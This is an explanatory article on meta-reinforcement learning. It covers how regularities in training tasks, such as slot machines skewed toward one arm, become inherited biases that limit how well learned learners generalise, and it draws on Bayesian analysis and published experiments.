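# How biases in meta-training tasks are inherited by learned learners and limit their generalisation

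## How a learner is trained on many tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. A task is one learning problem, such as a particular maze or game. This meta-training produces a learned learner, a system that improves at an unfamiliar task from its own experience of it. An optimisation process designs part of the learning algorithm, a job people have traditionally done by hand. It fits the algorithm to the tasks the researchers supply, including regularities that nobody meant the system to rely on.

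Suppose a learner is meta-trained on thousands of two-armed slot machines, each with its own payout rates, and the left arm nearly always pays far more than the right. The learner could try both arms and keep to the better one, but pulling left from the start earns more on these machines because it wastes no pulls on the right arm. If the trained learner is then given a machine whose right arm pays instead, it keeps pulling left despite the missing payouts. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021) use this case as a thought experiment in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* and trace the behaviour to the network's equations.

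Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, gave a learner 100 pulls on simulated slot machines with ten arms. In training, the reward was more likely under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and at test the even-numbered arms had that advantage instead. A recurrent network trained by a standard method learned well on machines like those in its training but failed on the reversed ones.

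### Rewards, policies and the two loops

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the learner receives an observation, which may be a camera image, a position on a grid or, with a slot machine, nothing. It then chooses an action. The environment returns a reward, which is higher for better outcomes, and moves to its next state. A policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action based on what the learner has observed. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one environment.

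*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that maps the data from all episodes so far to a policy. Normally a person writes that function, but in meta-reinforcement learning, machine learning finds all or part of it, using two loops. In the inner loop, the learner adapts to a single task. The outer loop runs more slowly, across tasks. It draws a task, runs the inner loop on it, measures the reward, and adjusts the parameters that govern how the inner loop adapts. The inner loop's entire experience of one task is called a lifetime, and it often spans several episodes. After meta-training, those parameters stay fixed and only the inner loop runs, a phase that *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) calls meta-testing.

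Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that has to find the pots and spices in kitchens with different layouts. The inner loop is the robot learning where things are in one customer's kitchen, while the outer loop trains it in hundreds of kitchens until it can search an unfamiliar one well.

In the notation of Kirsch and colleagues, the outer loop looks for parameters θ that solve

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim p(e)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\right]$$

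Here *e* is an environment and *p(e)* is the task distribution, which gives the environments used in meta-training and how often each one comes up. *L* is the number of steps in a lifetime, which lasts at least one episode. The reward at step *t* is *r<sub>t</sub>*, and γ is the discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1 that shrinks later rewards. The inner expectation averages over randomness within one environment, such as in the payouts and the learner's choices. The outer expectation averages over environments.

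The formula counts reward over a lifetime and has no term for learning. Learning raises the total only if the best behaviour differs from task to task and the learner cannot know beforehand which task it faces. If one fixed behaviour suits nearly all tasks in *p(e)*, it scores as well as learning or better. The sum also starts at the first step, so any reward lost while exploring lowers the total. Beck and colleagues describe a variant that leaves the first *K* episodes out of the sum, so learners trained that way can take more risks early on.

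### Black-box learners

In a black-box learner a single network with memory is both the policy and the learning algorithm. Two groups introduced the design in 2016. One called it RL². The other, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, called it deep meta-reinforcement learning. Kirsch and colleagues use the name MetaRNN, because the network is a recurrent neural network, one that carries an internal state from each step to the next. A single step looks like this:

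$$a_t,\ h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\ o_t,\ r_{t-1},\ a_{t-1})$$

The network *f* takes in the observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, its last action *a<sub>t−1</sub>*, the reward that followed, and its memory *h<sub>t−1</sub>*, and outputs the next action and an updated memory. The memory is reset for each new task but not between episodes of the same task, so what the learner found in its first episode is still available in its second. Only the outer loop changes the weights θ. At test time the weights are frozen, and everything the learner learns about the task is stored in *h*.

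The network must receive the last reward as an input, or it cannot connect its actions with their rewards. When Wang and colleagues removed this input, performance on every slot-machine task fell to chance. With the reward restored, they trained a network on 20,000 two-armed machines for 100 pulls each, with each arm's payout rate drawn independently at random. On new machines, with its weights frozen, the network lost less reward than two standard hand-designed algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but did not match the Gittins index, the optimal method for that problem.

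Another of their experiments shows how far a learned algorithm can depart from the usual ones. The learner had five pulls on a machine with eleven arms. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, one target arm gave 5, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount encoding which arm was the target (0.2 meant arm 2). On a single pull, the eleventh arm yields 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any of the others. The trained network pulled it once and then pulled the target arm for the remaining four pulls. UCB and Thompson sampling had no way to use the information in the eleventh arm's reward.

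### Learned update rules

The other main design keeps gradient descent in the inner loop. Gradient descent changes the weights of a network a little at a time, in the direction that lowers some loss. In ordinary reinforcement learning a person chooses that loss. Here the outer loop learns it, and the policy is a separate network with its own weights *w*:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\nabla_{w} J_{\phi}$$

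*J* is the learned loss, φ its parameters and α the step size. In a new task, φ stays fixed while the weights *w* change, unlike the weights of a black-box learner, which stay fixed at test time.

Oh et al. presented the Learned Policy Gradient in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). It learns both what the policy network should predict and how the network should learn from those predictions. Although trained only on toy environments, it reached non-trivial performance on Atari games. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues continued this work in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) and released the parameters of their learned rule, Disco103, under an open licence. Some systems replace other parts of the algorithm. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) covers a learned alternative to PPO, a widely used hand-designed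 method, and a learned optimiser with its own rule for turning gradients into weight changes.

The designs differ in how quickly they learn. Beck and colleagues class RL² among methods for lifetimes of a few episodes and the Learned Policy Gradient among those for hundreds of episodes or more. The designs also differ in what they can store from their training tasks. A black-box learner has separate weights for each action, so it can store "pull left" in them directly. A learned loss affects the policy only through gradient descent, which treats actions symmetrically, so its parameters can do little to favour any particular action.

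Some methods, such as MAML, lie between the two. MAML learns only a policy's starting weights and then applies a hand-written gradient step. Beck and colleagues say that, under specific conditions, it can learn a policy for any task, including tasks outside *p(e)*. RL² instead approximates the best possible behaviour for *p(e)*, and they warn that it may generalise poorly to other tasks.

### Transformers and language-model agents

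In-context reinforcement learning means improving at a task from the observations, actions and rewards held in a network's memory or input, with the weights unchanged. Laskin and colleagues coined the term. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places it among the black-box methods and traces it back to the recurrent networks of 2016. The main change since then has been the use of transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer reads a long record of earlier steps, called its context, each time it acts, rather than compressing the past into one internal state as a recurrent network does.

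The outer loop's objective can also leave out reward, as it does in algorithm distillation, the method of Laskin and colleagues. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved its whole learning history on each, from poor early performance to competence. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. To predict well, the transformer has to model the improvement itself, and when it runs on a new task it improves in the same way. This worked only with enough context. In a test where the learner searches a dark room for a hidden goal, it needed two to four episodes of history in its context to become nearly optimal.

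Most of this work used small models trained from scratch in games or robotics, as *Reward Is Enough* (2025) notes. Pretrained language models have since been trained the same way. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 4 billion parameters up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which stays in its context for the next attempt. Success in a later attempt also counts towards the earlier ones, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt, so a failure that yields information can be rewarded. This is the black-box design with text as the memory. Jiang and colleagues considered gradient steps in the inner loop but judged that they might take too much compute for language models. *MAGE* (2026) also treats a sequence of episodes as the inner loop, in games against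 a fixed opponent.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on five games, including Minesweeper and Blackjack. Each lifetime had three episodes, and the model received a reward for each episode it won. They then tested it on mazes and Mastermind, which were not used in training. By the third episode, it solved 55% of mazes, against 22% for the base model without this training, and 59% of Mastermind puzzles, against 27%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games, one episode at a time, raised the maze score to 45% but lowered the Mastermind score to 21%.

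The cause of a habit is harder to find in a language model, because the model was trained on an enormous amount of text before its first game. A habit it shows after the five games may come from that text rather than from the games. The obvious check is to see whether the base model has the same habit.

### Three meanings of "bias"

An inductive bias is an assumption that a learner makes before it has any data from the task. Every learner needs some, since a few pulls are compatible with many theories about the next one. Wang and colleagues write that efficient learning "naturally requires the operation of prior biases". They say that engineers can build these biases in, as they do with the convolutional networks used for images, or the system can acquire them by learning. The network trained on the eleven-armed machine acquired its bias by learning, and it beat the standard algorithms because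 it had learned to use the fact that the clue was always on the eleventh arm.

Bias can also mean a statistical skew in the tasks. The 95% advantage of the odd-numbered arms, for example, is a property of the slot machines and exists whether or not a learner is trained on them. A skew isn't necessarily a mistake, and a good learner should use it if the test machines have it too.

A learned learner has an inherited bias when it relies on a regularity of its training tasks even where that regularity does not hold. Kirsch and colleagues warn that task sets of reasonable size may contain "any number of biases in the data that a MetaRNN will inherit".

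A learner does not always inherit a bias from skewed training tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate the histories of UCB, a hand-designed algorithm, on machines with the same skew toward odd-numbered arms as the recurrent network's. When the skew was reversed, the transformer did nearly as well as UCB. This is probably because UCB tries every arm, so the histories also included exploration of the even-numbered arms.

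The same acquired assumption can help on some tasks and hurt on others. Wang and colleagues trained some learners on two-armed machines with linked arms, where one arm rewarded with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. These learners did better on linked machines than a learner trained on independent arms, because each pull gave them information about both arms, but they did worse on independent machines. Whether their assumption counts as an inherited bias therefore depends on the machine they are tested on.

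### Unseen tasks and unseen environments

A task can be new to a learner and still come from *p(e)*. Laskin and colleagues tested a transformer in a dark nine-by-nine room, where the positions of a hidden key and door give 6,561 possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 of these occurred in training, and the transformer performed nearly optimally on the rest. But the room, the actions and the size of the rewards were the same in every task. Success on unseen tasks does not guarantee success in an unseen environment, which is of a kind absent from *p(e)*. The learner that always pulls left would do very well on new machines, provided they came from its training distribution.

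Lin and colleagues left out larger Minesweeper boards and longer Wordle words because scores on such variants rise quickly, which makes it hard to tell adaptation from memory of the game.

Many published tests use tasks that are only partly new to the learner. *METTA* (2026) reports success rates up to about 40% ahead of other methods on held-out families of tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. In a plot of the learner's internal state, the new tasks lie close to related training tasks, which the paper presents as a sign of generalisation beyond memorisation. However, a learner that recognises the nearest training family and replays its solution could produce a similar plot. Moeini and colleagues mention this behaviour, known as task identification, as one hypothesis for why early black-box learners did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks.

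In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on new hidden rules in familiar games and on games absent from training. The model plays ten text games in a row that share a hidden rule. In number guessing, for instance, the target is supposedly any number from 1 to 1,000 but is always 137 or 793. With a new hidden rule in a familiar game, the meta-trained model earned on average 55% more reward than the base model. In a game absent from training, it earned 14% more. These figures come from different training runs and partly different games, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the advantage shrinks. The 14% also measures total reward, which a model can raise by playing each game better without learning anything from one game to the next. When number guessing was left out of training, the meta-trained model earned 20% more total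 reward in it than the base model, but its reward was 9% lower in the tenth game than in the first.

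## Why a skew in the training tasks becomes part of the learner

A learner that does not know which task it faces gets the highest average reward by starting with the behaviour that works best across the whole task distribution, and departing from it only as far as its experience of the task justifies.

A learned learner behaves like a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a prior (the probability of each hypothesis before any data arrive) and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior (the probabilities after the data). For the learned learner, the hypotheses are the training tasks and the prior is the task distribution *p(e)*. A skew in the tasks is therefore a skew in the prior, and a learner that did not reflect it would score worse in meta-training.

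### The task distribution as a prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training produces Bayesian behaviour even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network. Their simplest case is a network that predicts coin flips. The training program picks a coin at random, flips it repeatedly, and penalises the network whenever it gave the actual outcome a low probability. The network never receives the coin's identity.

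Suppose the first three flips are heads. Coins that favour heads produce this start more often than others, so they are over-represented among the training sequences that begin this way, in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. To keep its penalty low, the network only has to match how often heads comes next in those sequences. That frequency is the Bayesian prediction:

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

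Here θ is the coin, *x<sub>&lt;t</sub>* the flips so far, and *P(θ | x<sub>&lt;t</sub>)* the posterior probability of that coin.

The learner's predictions reflect the prior. If the training coins' chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best prediction after three heads in three flips is an 80% chance of a fourth. If those chances instead follow a Beta(1, 5) distribution, which averages one in six, the best prediction after the same three flips is 44%.

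The argument also applies to decisions. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to imitate the best action for each task approximates Thompson sampling, which picks one task at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) gives the same account of transformers trained this way. A network trained to maximise total reward instead approaches the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward under the prior. Under either kind of training, in-context learning "inherits the assumptions encoded by the pretraining mixture" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

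### A test of the Bayesian account

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks learn Bayes-optimal behaviour. They meta-trained recurrent networks, with lifetimes of 20 steps, on each of ten prediction tasks and four kinds of two-armed slot machine, all simple enough that they could compute the optimal behaviour exactly. They compared the networks with the exact solution by the probabilities they gave on the prediction tasks and by the rewards they earned on the slot machines, where several policies can be equally good. Across ten training runs per task, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the exact solution.

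One kind of slot machine was skewed towards arm 1, which paid two times in three on average, while arm 2 paid one time in three. Arm 1 was the better arm on five machines out of six. The Bayes-optimal policy for these machines starts with arm 1 and tries arm 2 only after poor results. The trained networks earned nearly the same reward as that policy, so they had very probably acquired the same preference for arm 1.

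Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memory with the exact solution's state. To predict a coin flip, the exact solution needs only the counts of heads and tails. A small extra network could translate the recurrent network's memory into this state with little change in the predictions. Translation in the other direction worked less well, probably because the recurrent network stored heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although both require the same prediction.

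All of this applies to tasks from the training distribution, networks with enough memory, and long training (100 million steps on the slot machines). In harder domains, the network may lack the capacity for the best policy, or training may not reach it. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the optimum. The Bayesian account describes the behaviour the objective favours, but a particular network can fall well short of it.

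### How much evidence it takes to overcome a skew

Suppose every slot machine has two arms, one that pays with probability 0.9 and one that pays with probability 0.1. Arm 1 is the better arm in a fraction *q* of the machines, and arm 2 is better in the rest. Before the first pull, the odds that arm 1 is better are *q* to 1 − *q*, or 19 to 1 when *q* = 0.95.

Arm 1 fails to pay with probability 0.1 if it is the good arm and 0.9 if it is the bad one. Each failure therefore divides the odds by 9, and each success multiplies them by 9. After *k* more failures than successes on arm 1, the odds are

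$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times 9^{-k}$$

Pulling either arm of these machines gives equally good information, so the learner gains nothing by exploring. The best policy is always to pull whichever arm is currently more likely to be the good one.

Each failure divides the odds in favour of arm 1 by 9. With *q* = 0.95, the odds are about 2 to 1 after one failure and 0.23 after two, so the learner should switch after the second. With *q* = 0.999, the odds start at 999 to 1 and are still 1.4 to 1 after three failures, so the learner should switch only after a fourth. With *q* = 1, the learner should never switch, because the odds are infinite and remain so after any number of failures.

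| Share of machines where arm 1 is better (*q*) | Failures in a row that justify switching | Average pulls before the first switch on a reversed machine | Most that learning can add to the average reward from 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.999 | 4 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 0.999999 | 7 | 8.75 | 0.00008 |
| 1 | never | never | 0 |

The last column compares learning with always pulling arm 1, which earns 90 in 100 pulls on an ordinary machine and 10 on a reversed one. Even a learner that always pulled the good arm would earn only 90 on either machine, so learning can add at most 80 times the share of reversed machines.

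### Rare tasks and absent tasks

An ideal Bayesian can still adapt to a task that was rare in training, but not to one that was absent. If reversed machines become one in a million instead of one in twenty, it needs only five more failures to switch. Ortega and colleagues give a general bound for prediction, in which the Bayesian's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the true task from the start by at most log(1/*P*), where *P* is the task's prior probability. The bound is about 10 bits for a task with a probability of one in a thousand and 20 bits for one in a million. For a task with probability zero, the extra loss has no limit.

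Over a long lifetime a fixed loss of 20 bits hardly matters. This is why theorists often ask only for a "grain of truth", meaning that the prior gives the true task some probability, however small. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, point out that this is little comfort when lifetimes are short. A news site may get to recommend only a few articles before a new reader leaves. For Thompson sampling with a wrong prior, they prove that the expected loss of reward is at most

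$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$$

*H* is the number of steps and *B* is the largest possible gap between the average payouts of two arms. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to any set of tasks. If a learner's prior has *q* = 0.95 and the real share is 0.90, TV is 0.05. No learner can lose more than *H* × *B*, so in this case the bound is uninformative from ten pulls onward. Simchowitz and colleagues show that for the worst priors the loss can grow with the square of *H*.

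A task absent from training may also produce an observation that no training task could, such as a payout of 5 when every training machine paid 0 or 1. Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero, so it gives no answer. A trained network still outputs an action, but that action depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Training can also include a task but omit some situations that arise in it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) warns that a model trained on one policy's experience may be unreliable in parts of an environment that a later, reward-maximising policy reaches.

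Real training can treat a rare task as if it were absent, partly because the sample may not contain it. If one machine in a thousand is reversed and the training set has 1,000 machines, there is a 37% chance that none of them is. Even when some are, the incentive to learn from them is tiny. In the table, learning adds at most 0.08 to an average of about 90 when *q* = 0.999, while luck alone typically moves the total of a single lifetime by about 3. The network also gets little practice at the point where it ought to switch arms, because a learner that starts with arm 1 sees four failures in its first four pulls in only about one lifetime in 1,300. Gradient descent can make the problem worse when tasks are this imbalanced.

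Something like this may have happened to Laskin and colleagues' recurrent network, which failed when the 95% skew toward odd-numbered arms was reversed. An ideal Bayesian with that prior should have recovered within the 100 pulls available. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses an in-context learner that did improve on machines with the opposite best arms, and concludes that the network must be running a learning process, since memorised solutions would have failed. This is a fair argument against pure memorisation, but a reversed machine may have been a rare case in the training distribution, as it was for Laskin and colleagues, so success on it does not show that a learner can cope with a task absent from training.

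The shape of the task distribution also matters. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme tasks are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. Heavier tails helped a model identify the right task after a shift, but made it generalise worse when training data were limited, because a few extreme tasks can dominate a small sample. Another approach is to have the model infer the prior. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer on many priors and began its input with example datasets from the current prior. The model matched exact Bayesian predictors, even on some priors outside its training range.

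### When the best learner does not learn

Meta-training can also produce a network that does not learn at all, and sometimes that is the optimal result. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, analysed a slot machine with a safe arm that always pays 0 and a risky arm. The risky arm's average payout μ differs between machines, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ<sub>p</sub>. Single payouts scatter around μ with standard deviation σ<sub>l</sub>. A learner with *T* pulls tries the risky arm *n* times, forms an estimate of μ, and spends the rest of its lifetime on the arm that looks better. Its expected total is

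$$-n + \mathbb{E}\left[(T-n)\,\mu\;p(\hat{\mu}>0)\right]$$

Each trial costs 1 on average. In return, if the estimate μ̂ comes out positive, the learner collects μ on every remaining pull.

Learning is easiest when there is no scatter, because a single trial reveals μ. If σ<sub>p</sub> is 1, the risky arm is better on 16% of machines, and trying it is worthwhile if the lifetime is more than about 13 pulls. If σ<sub>p</sub> is 0.5, the risky arm is better on only 2.3% of machines, and the lifetime has to exceed about 236 pulls. A learner with 100 pulls then does best if it never tries the risky arm, although it misses the better arm on that 2.3% of machines.

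Scatter raises the threshold further, because the learner needs several trials to get a usable estimate. Learning may therefore not be worthwhile, either because the tasks are too alike or because they differ a great deal but the lifetime is too short to find out how and then use that information.

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks over a grid of values for σ<sub>p</sub> and σ<sub>l</sub>, with several lifetimes, and found the same sharp divide between learning and not learning. The divide shifted with the lifetime, as the theory predicts. A network trained on the non-learning side pulled the safe arm even on machines where the risky arm was better.

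In one experiment, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights were trained on tasks where learning was a slightly better strategy than a fixed habit. Some networks explored, and others never tried the risky arm. The two strategies earn almost the same on these tasks, so training can settle on either. The same task distribution can thus give one network a fixed habit and another a learning algorithm, so a single training run is weak evidence about what a distribution produces.

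A similar pattern appeared in a small maze with three hidden rewards. The smallest was in the same place in every training maze, the medium one had 5 possible places, and the largest had 11. After each reward, the learner returned to the start and could collect again. Networks trained with short lifetimes walked back and forth to the small reward. Those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest lifetimes searched for the large one.

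Each of these strategies suits the lifetime the learner was trained with. Given more time than in training, a short-lifetime learner keeps collecting the small reward and never finds the others. A long-lifetime learner given little time may spend most of it searching. In the maze tests, reward per step fell as the test lifetime moved away from the training lifetime in either direction. The effect depends on the task, since Mikulik and colleagues' networks, trained on 20-step lifetimes, still did well at 30 steps. Lange and Sprekeler see a practical problem for robots. Engineers want a robot to adapt quickly so that it doesn't damage itself. This suggests training with short lifetimes, but those favour fixed habits.

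### The case for inherited bias

Ortega and colleagues show why a learner needs a prior by asking what follows 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people say 5, but the formula *t*⁴ − 10*t*³ + 35*t*² − 49*t* + 24 also produces those four numbers, followed by 29. Both continuations fit the data, so the preference for 5 must come from a prior, which a meta-trained learner gets from its training tasks.

Wang and colleagues make the strongest practical case for this with their linked arms, whose payout rates add to 1. Their "easy" training set is the slot-machine example above with *q* = 0.5. After arm 1 fails once, a learner that relies on the link can be 90% sure that arm 2 is the good arm. The learners trained on linked machines did about as well there as the Gittins index, the optimal method for independent arms.

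The assumption also carried over to new payout rates. Learners trained on machines with rates of 0.25 and 0.75 did as well on machines with rates of 0.4 and 0.6 as learners trained on the latter, or marginally better. Learners trained on the 0.4 and 0.6 machines did poorly on the other linked machines, perhaps because the arms are so hard to tell apart that these learners never properly solved their training tasks.

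The same kind of assumption works with images. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, each episode had two new images, one worth 1 point and the other −1. From the second trial on, the trained learner always chose the rewarded image, even if its first choice was wrong. One bad result is enough to identify the rewarded image if exactly one of the two is rewarded. The shortcut would mislead the learner if there were three images or if none were rewarded.

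Researchers seldom choose the training tasks so that such shortcuts will hold later. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing*, Zighem and Vie (2026) complain that most researchers working on in-context reinforcement learning hand-pick families of tasks and never ask which distribution would be best. They trained a network on random synthetic environments with varied sizes, layouts, noise and rewards. On a three-by-three grid world, it needed a median of 6 episodes, against 16 for UCB-VI, a hand-designed algorithm that builds a model of the environment, and 469 for Q-learning, a classic method that does not. They leave open how well their network performs when its prior is wrong.

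### What more training tasks can repair

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives an upper bound on the return a learner loses when it moves from *n* training environments to a different target distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}{n}}\right)$$

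*P* is the training distribution and *Q* is the target distribution. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. *I* is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity contains about another. θ denotes the meta-trained parameters, *M<sub>i</sub>* a training environment, and φ<sub>i</sub> the policy the learner reaches in that environment.

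The term with *I*(θ; *M*) measures how much the parameters depend on the particular environments in the sample. It shrinks as *n* grows, unless *I*(θ; *M*) grows just as fast. The term with φ measures how much each adapted policy retains about its own environment. It is an average over environments, so adding more of them does not drive it to zero. The bound does not prove Liu's conclusion that some error remains even without any shift, because an upper bound above zero still allows the error to be zero.

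The mismatch term, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), does not depend on *n*, so adding a million more slot machines with *q* = 0.95 would leave it unchanged. Only changing the training distribution or the target can reduce it.

Liu also splits the mismatch by its source:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)\le D(\text{initial states})+(H+1)\max_{s,a}\left[D(\text{transitions})+D(\text{rewards})\right]$$

Transitions are the rules for how an action changes the state. A difference in the initial states counts once, at the start of an episode. Differences in transitions and rewards count at each of the *H* + 1 steps, and the bound uses the state *s* and action *a* where they are largest. The total variation distance used by Simchowitz and colleagues does not separate these differences.

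The bound is a very loose estimate of the actual loss. If an action always gave a reward of 1 in training and always gives 0.9 in the target, *D* is infinite. For the two-armed machines, training at *q* = 0.95 and testing on an even mix gives a *D* of about 0.49. The bound then allows the learner to lose 99% of the largest possible return, although an ideal Bayesian would waste only a few pulls on each reversed machine.

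Liu has a separate result for learners trained on a broad set of tasks and tested on a subset of it. In that setting, adding training tasks can weaken the guarantee if the new tasks have little to do with the test tasks.

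## How action preferences are absorbed

An action preference is a tendency to choose an action regardless of observations and rewards. It is one of the simplest biases to inherit, because it only requires training tasks that share a best action. Such a preference often increases reward before the learner can identify its task. But training can also produce a preference that lowers reward on the training tasks.

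### Separate weights for each arm

The learner that always pulls the left arm, here called arm 1, owes this habit to the structure of its network, as Kirsch and colleagues argue. In its simplest form, a black-box learner updates unit *b* of its memory and output like this:

$$h_b \leftarrow g\Big(\sum_i x_i\, v_{ib}\Big)$$

The list *x* holds the old memory and the network's inputs, including the last reward, and *g* is a fixed function. The outer loop can adjust each unit's column of weights *v* separately, so it can find weights that raise the probability of arm 1 at every step and give the reward no influence.

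REINFORCE, a classic hand-designed algorithm, offers no place to store such a habit. It gives each arm a score and converts the scores into probabilities π. After a pull of arm *i* that pays *r*, the scores change by

$$\Delta l_i = \alpha\, r\,(1-\pi_i), \qquad \Delta l_j = -\alpha\, r\,\pi_j$$

where *j* is the other arm and α the step size. Suppose both arms start at a probability of one half and α is 0.1. A reward of 1 from arm 1 raises that arm's score by 0.05 and lowers the other's by 0.05. The same reward from arm 2 does exactly the reverse. Swapping the arms' names only swaps the updates, so the algorithm has to find the better arm afresh on each machine, and it can find it on either side.

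Learned update rules are protected from absorbing action preferences only if the learned loss treats all actions alike. Kirsch and colleagues point out that earlier designers took care to ensure this. For example, the loss in the Learned Policy Gradient receives the log-probability of the chosen action but not the action itself. A loss that received the action's number could learn to favour a particular action, such as action 1.

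The black-box learner ignores all rewards only if the task distribution is completely one-sided or the network falls short of the Bayesian ideal.

Separate weights do no visible harm when the training tasks favour no action. Kirsch and colleagues also trained learners on two-armed bandits where both arms had the same distribution of payouts. The recurrent network did about as well on these as SymLA, their black-box learner with built-in permutation invariance, which means that relabelling inputs or actions doesn't affect how well it learns.

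### Shuffled control tasks

Most environments list their observations and actions in a fixed order. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the first observation is usually the pole's angle and the first action moves the cart left. Kirsch and colleagues tested whether learners depend on this order in CartPole and two other classic control tasks. In Acrobot the learner swings up a two-jointed arm, and in MountainCar it drives an underpowered car out of a valley.

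The recurrent network and SymLA were meta-trained on each environment in its standard layout, with lifetimes of 500 steps. They were then tested either in that layout or with the observations and actions shuffled. The two performed comparably in the standard layout. With shuffling, the recurrent network failed, while SymLA quickly learned to identify each input and action and performed as well as before.

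This test measures more than an action preference, because Kirsch and colleagues shuffled observations and actions together. A failure could as easily come from misreading the pole's angle as from choosing the wrong action. The recurrent network also saw only one layout during meta-training, so learning to identify the layout would not have helped it. Its failure shows that a black-box learner will store a convention that never varies, but does not show how much variation would prevent this.

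Later work on transformers gives conflicting evidence on that point. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, 2023) trained a transformer by algorithm distillation in a dark room where each action was a sequence of three moves. Its success rate fell when they reordered the 50 training actions, and adding reordered action sets to the training data did not help. However, the transformer in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identified all 20 held-out orderings in another dark room, from 100 samples of experience each. It may have succeeded because the goal was always in the same corner, so it only had to learn what the actions did.

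### A model with two contexts

A skew can produce a preference even when the learner can see which action is best. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, a paper from Alibaba, show this in a problem small enough to analyse exactly. Each episode consists of one choice between two actions. Before choosing, the policy observes one of two contexts, which here means a pair of numbers giving the reward for each action:

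$$z^{(1)} = (0.6,\ 0.4), \qquad z^{(2)} = (0.4,\ 0.6)$$

Action 1 is better in the first context and action 2 in the second. The mixture ρ is the share of training episodes with the first context. The model has no memory or inner loop, so it represents how training shapes a policy rather than a complete learned learner.

The policy is a softmax, which turns a score for each action into probabilities. With two actions it reduces to

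$$\pi(1\mid z) = \sigma\,(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The value inside σ is the log-odds of choosing action 1. The weights *w* multiply the observed numbers, so their effect depends on the context. The terms *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>, which engineers call biases, add the same amount in both contexts, so their difference is a preference for one action regardless of context.

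Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the log-odds of the correct action in the first context, and *m*<sub>2</sub> the same in the second:

$$m_1 = 0.6w_1 - 0.4w_2 + b_1 - b_2, \qquad m_2 = -0.4w_1 + 0.6w_2 - b_1 + b_2$$

The wrong action always pays 0.4 and the correct one 0.6, so the expected reward is

$$J_\rho = 0.4 + 0.2\,\big[\rho\,\sigma(m_1) + (1-\rho)\,\sigma(m_2)\big]$$

For any ρ strictly between 0 and 1, the learner must follow the context every time to approach the maximum of 0.6, so the objective never requires an action preference. This differs from the slot machines, where the learner cannot see which arm is good.

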